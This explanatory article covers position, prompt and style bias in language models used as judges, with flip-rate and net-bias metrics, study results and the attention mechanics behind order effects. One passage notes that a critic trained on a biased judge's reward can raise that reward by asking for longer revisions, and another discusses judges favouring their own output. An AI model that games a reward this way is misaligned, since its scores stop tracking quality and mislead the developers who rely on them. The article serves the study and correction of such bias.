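# Position, Prompt and Style Bias in Language Models Used as Judges, and How It Is Corrected

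## How a language model judges text

A large language model used to grade text is called a judge. It is given a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score or names the better answer. Researchers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot tasks, such as writing an essay or advising on a contract, have no answer key that a program could check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* as the first systematic study of the practice.

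Verdicts also depend on factors unrelated to quality. A judge may change its preference when the two answers swap positions (position bias), or when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning (prompt sensitivity). It may also favour one writing or formatting style over another when the content is the same (style bias).

### One comparison, step by step

Zheng and colleagues give a complete example in which GPT-4 judges two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from the chatbot GPT-3.5 and the other from the chatbot Vicuna-13B. A program combines the instructions, the question and the two answers into one prompt, in that order. It puts one answer under the heading "Assistant A" and the other under "Assistant B", so the judge isn't told which chatbot wrote which answer. These two places for answers are called slots.

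The instructions require the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge must write a short explanation and then give its verdict in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A short program extracts the letter from the brackets. In one comparison, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph favouring the first answer as more detailed and better organised. When the answers were swapped, it found the other answer more detailed, even though it had been told to ignore order.

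The letter alone doesn't show how strongly the model favored that verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. It might put 55% on A and 45% on B, or 99% on A and 1% on B, and the written verdict could be "A" in both cases. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking the most probable option with averaging all the options, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, mostly because of how the two methods handle ties. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored answers from 1 to 9, both answers had the same most probable score in 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. In those tied pairs, the better answer had the higher average score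 69% of the time.

Having a judge write an explanation before its label also affects the result, and doesn't always improve it. Once a judge has written a paragraph for one side, the label probabilities become more concentrated. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored single answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When judges gave scores that were read as averages, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small models that had to name a winner directly did much worse without an explanation. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specially for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on one dataset.

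Those models date from 2024, and with newer ones it is often impossible to read the verdict from token probabilities, which is the better method. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that most of the providers did not expose these probabilities, so their users get only the letter in brackets.

### Scores and ranked lists

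The example above is pairwise judging. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a number. The version by Zheng and colleagues uses nearly the same instructions and a scale from 1 to 10. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' mathematics, pairwise ranking suits collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work where the absolute mark matters, such as grading against a rubric (a list of criteria with points).

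Pairwise comparison also requires many more judgments than pointwise scoring. Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 judgments per question, or 380 if the judge sees every pair in both orders, while pointwise scoring takes 20. A pointwise judge also sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favor an answer for being shown first or second. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two good answers, and that its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

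A judge can also rank a whole list at once. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o got about 87% of the implied pairs right on the MT-Bench data when it ranked six answers directly, compared with 83% when it scored them one by one. Direct ranking was also the most prone to position bias of the list formats they tried.

Tests of judges are divided the same way. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses pointwise items, each with one text and a human score or correctness label; pairwise items, with two texts and a human preference; and listwise items, with several texts and a human ranking. Any format can include a reference answer, which helps a lot where the judge is weak. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4, tested on ten math questions with the answers shown in both orders, accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the standard prompt and 3 times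 out of 20 when given a reference solution.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and training rewards

Benchmarks with open-ended answers now rely heavily on language models as judges. *Magis-Bench* (2026) consists of 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. Four judge models used the official rubrics to grade the answers of 23 models, which included some of the judges. Each judge cost roughly four to six dollars per model graded. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, selected its judge by comparing candidates' scores with those of three legal experts, who graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was chosen because its scores correlated best with the experts' scores.

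One current leaderboard that uses such judges is GDPval-AA v2.1, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models produce files for realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, and the files are compared blind in pairs, according to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. A panel of judges makes the comparisons, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player gains points by winning, with more points for beating stronger opponents, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. An earlier version of the leaderboard used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

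Judges also supply the reward when developers train a model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes training a critic, a model that comments on a draft so that another model can revise it. In one of three reward schemes, a judge compares the draft with the revision and returns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. Training then favours critiques that received a higher reward than others for the same draft. Bias is arguably more harmful here than on a leaderboard, because the trained model adapts to it. If the judge favours long revisions, for example, the critic can increase its reward by asking for them.

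In all of these uses the judge may be grading its own work, which is called self-evaluation. In the simplest case, a model scores its own single answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a translation system, SSR-Zero, in which one model alternates between translating and judging the translations. In pairwise self-evaluation, a model chooses between its own answer and someone else's, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 study. The term also covers a model grading output from its own family. In Magis-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the newer Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each graded themselves and finished near the top. The four judges' rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical), so it is unlikely that any one judge strongly favoured itself, though all four could share a preference. A judge shows self-preference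 when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants.

### Bias, noise and calibration

An ideal judge would pick the same winner if the answers were reordered, the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, or an answer was rewritten with changes only to its style. But style is sometimes part of what the judge is meant to assess. Artificial Analysis, for example, compares submissions on presentation as a separate criterion in its AA-Briefcase benchmark. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should look first at whether an answer follows the instructions, then at whether it is correct, and use style only to choose between answers that do both.

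Judges fall short of the ideal in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is repeat noise, which means that the same prompt sent twice may get two different verdicts. Much of this noise comes from the random choice of tokens, which users can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature, but some remains even at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times at that setting, and their judges' self-agreement on MT-Bench averaged 0.944, where 1 is perfect.

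Bias has a direction. Suppose that a judge's score is

$$s = q + b + e,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $b$ a fixed bonus for, say, standing in the first slot, and $e$ a random error that differs from run to run. The average of $n$ independent runs shrinks the typical size of $e$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $b$ exactly where it was. A judge can therefore be very stable and badly biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest self-agreement of all the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for it, 0.992, yet the share of its verdicts for the first slot was 19 percentage points away from one half. Noise can also pass for bias: some verdicts would have changed after a swap even if nobody had swapped anything, so a careful study measures repeat noise first.

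Calibration has two senses in this literature. In statistics, a judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 80%. Wang and colleagues measure this by averaging, over all pairs, the squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In research on bias, calibration means any adjustment to a judge's procedure or scores that removes the effect of irrelevant features. A judge that is calibrated in the statistical sense may still need this adjustment, because all its errors could favour the longer answer. From here on, calibration means the adjustment unless otherwise noted.

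### Why agreement with people can mislead

Researchers usually show that a judge works by measuring how often it agrees with human graders. The best-known figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues built for their 2023 study, with ten questions in each of eight categories from writing to math. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human votes 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

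That 85% covers only votes without ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted, so the figure excludes the pairs on which a swap reversed the verdict. With ties and conflicts included, agreement was 66%. Easy pairs also raise agreement and hide small biases, which can change only close verdicts. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Tan and colleagues point out that human graders may themselves prefer an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible, and a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often.

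Then there is luck. Two graders who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Norman and colleagues computed it for all 21 judges, and their headline result is that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48.

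Chance can't account for most of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48, although the drop has been attributed to it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the two numbers cover different pairs. The 85% excludes pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and judges are poor at reproducing human ties. The 2023 figures fit this reading, since 66% agreement with ties counted and a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.49. So 0.48 is a fair measure of how well judges reproduce the full set of human labels, but not of how much of the 85% agreement was due to chance.

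JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer, without relying on human preferences. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style is similar and a judge must rely mostly on correctness. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score zero, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

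GPT-4o reached 57% in the original tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 64% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 45% on pairs made from its own answers, partly because those pairs were harder for other judges too. The scores of 2026 are much higher, though Norman and colleagues used a single judgment per pair for them, which is more lenient. A selection from their results:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
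|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

These 21 judges look almost equally good on MT-Bench, but Llama 3.3 70B drops from fifth place there to twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so GPT-5.4 in particular might do better in normal use.

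A judge can rank models well even if its individual verdicts are unreliable. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared model rankings from pairwise comparisons with rankings by accuracy, on tasks where the right answers are known, and found strong agreement. Over thousands of comparisons, errors that affect all models at the same rate mostly cancel out. They do not cancel if the judge favors one model's writing style. Averaging also helps much less when a training reward acts on each verdict separately.

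## How the order of answers changes the verdict

To test a judge for position bias, researchers show it each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. A judge that looks only at the content picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, it has chosen the same position twice, so researchers can count each reversal as a preference for either the first position or the second.

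### Flip rate and net position bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers a different answer after the two answers swap places. Net position bias is how much the share of verdicts for the answer shown first differs from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 200 verdicts, and in 40 of the pairs it picks a different answer when the order is swapped. The other 60 pairs give 60 verdicts to each slot, because the same answer wins in both positions. If 20 of the flipped pairs favour the first slot and 20 favour the second, each slot gains another 40 verdicts, so the first slot has half of the 200 and the net bias is zero. If all 40 favour the first slot, it gets 60 + 80 = 140 verdicts, or 70%, and the net bias is 0.20.

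In general, if $f_1$ of $N$ pairs flip in favour of the first slot and $f_2$ in favour of the second, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{N}, \qquad \text{net position bias} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2N}.$$

A positive net bias means the judge favors the first slot. If the judge must name a winner, the net bias can't be larger than half the flip rate.

Whether the flip rate or the balance of flips between the two slots matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. Suppose 40% of verdicts flip when the answers are swapped, and a leaderboard always puts one of two equally good chatbots in the first slot. That chatbot wins 70% of its comparisons if every flip favours the first slot, and the correct 50% if the flips are balanced. Balance doesn't help when the verdicts serve as a training reward, because in 40% of pairs the reward still goes to whichever answer was in the slot the judge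 favoured for that pair.

### Early evidence and the study of 15 judges

The conflicting verdicts that Zheng and colleagues counted as ties in 2023 were early evidence of position bias, which could be large enough to decide a whole comparison. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) reports that changing the order of the answers alone could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions, with ChatGPT as the judge.

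In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 15 judges and over 150,000 verdicts. On the MT-Bench questions, each judge gave 4,800 verdicts comparing the answers of 30 models with Vicuna-13B's. On DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, each judge gave 2,240 verdicts comparing the solutions of ten models with human solutions. The final version of the paper came out in December 2025, but the judges are models from 2023 and 2024.

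To check for random variation, they also sent a sample of the prompts three times each at temperature 1. The better judges gave their most common verdict in over 95% of the runs. GPT-4, for example, did so in 97% of its runs on MT-Bench, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs, and random variation can't explain most of those changes.

Instead of net bias, Shi and colleagues report a score called preference fairness, which runs from −1 (the judge always picks the first slot) to 1 (always the second). The formula looks complicated. It multiplies the number of flips towards each slot by that slot's share of all flips, and takes the difference:

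$$f_2 \cdot \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2} - f_1 \cdot \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2} = f_2 - f_1.$$

So the complicated part cancels. After scaling by the largest possible value, $N$, the score is just the net position bias doubled, with the sign reversed. That makes it possible to restate some of their results in the terms used here:

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Net bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, DevBench | Net bias, DevBench |
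|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 0.01, second slot | 17% | 0.07, first slot |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 0.01, second slot | 21% | 0.08, second slot |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 0.06, first slot | 20% | 0.06, first slot |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | under 0.01 | 24% | 0.11, second slot |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 0.09, second slot | 77% | 0.38, second slot |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 0.15, second slot | 34% | 0.03, first slot |

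When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs, with almost no net preference for either position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict about as often on DevBench, but nearly all of those changes favored the answer in the second position. Flip rates alone would not reveal this difference between the two judges.

Four of the judges also had to pick the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in every slot. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders in 68% of cases, compared with 76% for pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% for pairs to 34% for triples. Part of that drop comes from the stricter test, since three verdicts have to match instead of two. A judge that guessed at random would be consistent on 50% of pairs and 11% of triples.

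### Judges that repeat themselves and still depend on order

Norman and colleagues measured newer judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. The net bias of their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. A selection:

| Judge | Net bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Self-agreement, MT-Bench |
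|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |

Like Qwen 3 8B, the earlier example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a stable but biased judge. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox.

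Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 have almost equal flip rates on MT-Bench, but more of MiniMax M2.7's flips would have happened without a swap. It judged each pair three times, and 94.3% of its runs agreed with the majority verdict. With three runs, disagreement usually means a two-to-one split, so about 17% of the pairs had a split vote. Two runs of the same prompt would therefore differ on about 11% of all pairs, which is more than half its flip rate of 18%. For Qwen 3 8B, 99.5% of the runs agreed with the majority, so two runs would differ on at most 1% of the pairs, and nearly all of its flips come from the order.

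The same rough calculation gives about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is as high as its flip rate, so these figures show no sign that order affects its verdicts on MT-Bench.

The net bias figures need more caution. As shown above, net bias can't exceed half the flip rate if the judge always names a winner, but it exceeds that limit for nine of the 17 judges. For Qwen 3 8B, it is larger than the whole flip rate (0.192 against 0.189). Norman and colleagues do not explain this. The most likely cause is ties, which MT-Bench allows. A judge that calls 20% of the pairs a tie and favors neither slot gives the first slot 40% of its verdicts. If ties stay in the total, the formula turns this into a bias of 0.10. Norman and colleagues publish only absolute values, so this shortfall would look the same as a preference for the second slot.

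The large net bias values may therefore be too high, and they don't show which slot a judge favours. The main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on them. Qwen 3 8B hardly ever changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same, but it does so on 19% of the pairs when the order of the answers changes.

Why some judges do better than others is also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net bias of 0.002, about one sixtieth that of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Pro isn't among the 17 judges with a flip rate, so its low net bias could reflect very few flips or many flips that cancelled out. The comparison is also uneven because Pro could use up to 128 tokens to reason before it answered, while Flash could use none.

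Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094. These results are weak evidence on whether reasoning helps, because the researchers had switched it off in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same 128 tokens as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Close answers flip most often

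Norman and colleagues report mostly lower flip rates than Shi and colleagues, but this does not show that position bias is going away, because a flip rate depends on the pairs of answers being compared as well as on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, with a flip rate of 20% on MT-Bench questions in the earlier one and 7.7% in the later one. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the answers it compared and from how the two groups ran the test.

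The most important property of the pairs seems to be how close the two answers are in quality. Shi and colleagues defined the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate against the baseline and one half, counting every tie and every flipped pair as half a win. Every judge's verdicts became more consistent as the gap grew. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt made very little difference.

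Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a share $c$ of the pairs is consistent and the rest count as half wins, the win rate must lie between $(1-c)/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, so the gap can't exceed $c/2$. A gap of 0.4 therefore requires a consistency of at least 80% for any judge. The finding that small gaps went with many flips is empirical, because two models could each clearly win half of the questions, which would give a gap of zero without any flips. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* provides separate support. According to Shi and colleagues, it measured the gap by the difference between the two answers' scores, and conflicting verdicts were less common when that difference was larger.

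A pair of answers that is close for one judge may not be close for another. The paired answers in JudgeBench differ mainly in whether they are correct, so a judge that can't find the mistake sees two about equally good answers and has little besides their order to decide between them. The average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, but the change varied widely between judges. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 7.7% to 25.3%. Both judges pick the correct answer only about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are right about 96% of the time, flipped on only about 2% of the pairs, less often than on MT-Bench.

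Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark to test what happens when the answers are close for every judge. Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the other order. In the first edition, announced on 21 April 2026, the median judge changed its verdict on 45% of the decisive pairs (apparently those for which it named a winner both times). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%.

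A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would flip on half of the pairs. The median judge did only slightly better. GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%, a rate that random guessing can't produce over many pairs, so it has to favour a slot. For example, a judge that ignored the stories and picked one slot 78% of the time would flip on 66% of the pairs ($0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 0.66$).

The same judge, GPT-5.4, flipped on about 11% of the pairs in each of the two benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used. Both numbers are right, because most pairs in MT-Bench are not close enough for the order to matter. A user who compares two versions of the same prompt or two similar drafts is in a situation much more like Mazur's. A wrong choice between two nearly identical stories does very little harm, but many such choices do harm when they all favor the same position. Judging whether they do requires the net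 bias as well as the flip rate.

### The favoured slot depends on the judge and the task

The position a judge prefers can change from one benchmark to another. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. Gemini 1.0 Pro's preference also switched between the two benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on one benchmark and a clear one on the other.

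Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found much larger differences between judges on a single task. They asked three models to compare summaries of the same text, using SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The judges saw every pair in both orders at temperature 0, and ties were allowed. These are the pairs on which the verdict depended on the order:

| Judge | Order-sensitive pairs | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
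|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column holds cases such as a win in one order and a tie in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders in 794 cases and the first slot in both orders in one case. The counts exclude pairs on which the order made no difference, so 794 out of 908 shows the direction of its bias rather than its flip rate. The three models judged the same material, so their totals can still be compared, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than six times as many order-sensitive pairs as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

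On MT-Bench, the same Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 12.3% and a modest net bias of 0.041. The summaries may be closer to each other than the MT-Bench answers. The prompts also differed, since Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter, while the judges of Norman and colleagues wrote out some reasoning. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately for this model, so it isn't clear how much of the bias comes from the task and how much from the format.

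Zhang and colleagues also describe position bias with a small model of the judge, which is helpful for understanding the results in this section. Let $\theta$ be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, based on content, and let $\beta$ be the advantage of standing in the first slot. A third number, $\tau$, sets how readily the judge calls a tie on this pair. When A stands first, the probabilities of "A", "tie" and "B" are proportional to

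$$e^{\theta+\beta}, \qquad e^{\tau}, \qquad e^{-(\theta+\beta)}.$$

Putting B first changes only the sign of $\beta$. The more probable winner therefore depends on the order exactly when $|\theta| < |\beta|$, meaning that the advantage of the slot is larger than the difference in quality. This is why swapping the order changes the likely winner for pairs close in quality but not for clearly unequal ones.

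The estimates of $\beta$ were about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where a negative value means an advantage for the second slot. If two summaries are equally good and the judge names a winner, the odds in favour of the second slot are $e^{-2\beta}$ to one, or about 110 to one for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to one for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to one for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose estimate is compatible with no bias. The model assumes that a judge has the same $\beta$ on every pair. That may be reasonable within one dataset, but the sign changes between MT-Bench and DevBench show that an estimate from one task can't be relied on for another.

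### Why a test with identical answers finds almost no bias

Soumik (2026) seems to contradict these findings. In a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, he concludes that position bias is now negligible. He tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and none had a bias above 0.04. He suggests that better instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow directions, has removed the problem.

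His measure is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. Without ties, this is twice the net position bias, so 0.04 on his scale is 0.02 on the scale used here, which makes the result look even stronger. But all five models also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 12% of the MT-Bench pairs and 22% of the JudgeBench pairs.

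Soumik's choice of pairs explains this result. He gave each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed it to call a tie. Any preference between identical answers must come from the slot, but a judge that detects the match can answer "tie" every time, without its preference for a slot affecting the verdict.

The model from *BayesJudge* can quantify this. A judge with a strong preference for the first slot ($\beta = 1$) picks that slot 88% of the time when it must name a winner between two different but equally good answers. If the two answers are identical, a tie becomes very attractive, say $\tau = 5$. The same judge then calls a tie in 98% of cases, and the difference between its probabilities of picking the first and second slots shrinks to less than 0.02. This judge would easily pass by Soumik's measure, although its preference for the first slot has not changed.

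The sample is also small. With 50 pairs, a score of 0.04 amounts to two verdicts. The test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that these judges recognise identical answers and rarely report a difference between them. It does not show how they judge two answers that are close but different, where Mazur found a median flip rate of 45%.

Soumik separates position bias from what he calls position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes. When he showed Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted every disagreement as a tie, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties. This includes pairs that the judge called a tie in both orders, so the share of verdicts that changed with the order is lower. Norman and colleagues put the model's flip rate on MT-Bench at 7.4%. At that rate, the verdict on about one pair in 14 depends on the order, even though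 the judge's net bias is only 0.008.

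## Why order matters inside the model

When a language model compares two answers, it processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. One answer therefore has to come before the other, and the model processes earlier and later text differently.

### The causal mask and positional encodings

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and updates that vector in a series of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens. For token $i$, the result is

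$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, while $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key, only sets the scale. The causal mask prevents a token from drawing on later tokens, so the sums stop at $i$. A positional encoding adjusts the queries and keys according to each token's position, so the weight depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

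Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that order can affect the calculation only through the mask and the positional encoding. The other operations in a transformer process each token separately and give the same result whatever its position. In a judge's prompt, the model processes the first answer without information from the second, while every token of the second answer can use information from the first. Swapping the answers therefore changes how the model represents both.

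Their method, PINE, removes this asymmetry. It lets the two answers attend to each other and assigns their positions by an importance score that does not depend on their order in the prompt. They prove that the output is then the same whichever answer comes first.

They also report that PINE makes judges more accurate, mostly by 8 to 10 percentage points on the reasoning part of RewardBench, but their baseline looks odd. Llama 3 8B was right on 80.3% of these pairs when the better answer always came first, on 66.0% when it always came second, and on 65.3% when the order was random. Random order should give a score near the midpoint of the first two, about 73%, which is roughly the same as PINE's 73.4%. For Llama 3 70B, the midpoint is 84% and PINE reached 87.6%, so some gain remains even against the midpoint.

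The argument explains how order can matter, but not which slot benefits. Across RewardBench, Qwen 1.5 4B picked the better answer in 29.5% of pairs when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. Assuming the model always named a winner, its net bias was 0.24 towards the second slot. Qwen 1.5 110B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 87.2% and 75.7%, a net bias of 0.06 towards the first slot.

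### How depth and distance pull in opposite directions

The number of layers may explain part of this difference. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculated how much each token of the prompt contributes to a later token after many layers of attention. They count direct attention as well as indirect routes through the tokens in between. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. The share of the token at position $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

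$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks faster for later tokens.

An example with three tokens shows why order matters. If each token divides its attention equally between itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer the third token is an equal mix of all three. But the second token is now half first token, so after two layers the third token is 61% first token, 28% second token and 11% itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

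Positional encodings usually work against this, because they reduce attention to distant tokens. In the simplest version, the decay mask, the weight falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each token of distance. Over $t$ layers, the contribution of a token $x$ positions back is then roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor grows with the number of routes between the two tokens, and the second penalizes distance. The contribution is largest at $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. With $m = 0.1$, that is about 95 tokens back in a model with 10 layers and about 285 in one with 30. Rotary encoding, the most widely used type, has a much gentler penalty.

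Wu and colleagues then trained small attention networks on a retrieval task in which the relevant item was equally likely to appear at any position. Deeper networks still favoured early items, and positional encodings weakened this preference. When the relevant item was always first or last during training, networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends of the sequence.

This theory can't predict what a particular judge will do. The networks it describes have one attention head per layer and lack the feed-forward layers of a real model. The first token of a judge's prompt also belongs to the instructions, so in the limit neither answer would have any influence. The tendency for earlier text to gain influence with depth does carry over to judges, but other factors can outweigh it. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B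 favours late positions when it answers questions from a set of texts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when models score with a rubric and are given the same prompt, some prefer the first position, some the last, and some are fairly balanced.

### A preference for the letter A

Each slot usually has a label. In the prompt described at the start, the first answer is under "Assistant A" and the judge votes for it by writing "A". A judge that is more likely to write the letter A would therefore appear to favour the first slot. Swapping the answers doesn't separate the two biases, because the label A stays with the first slot. A better test leaves the answers in place but labels the first one B and the second one A. If the judge now switches to the second slot, it was following the label.

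Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two effects by testing 20 models on multiple-choice questions. (This Zheng is not the lead author of the MT-Bench study.) Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, but 68.2% when the correct option was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

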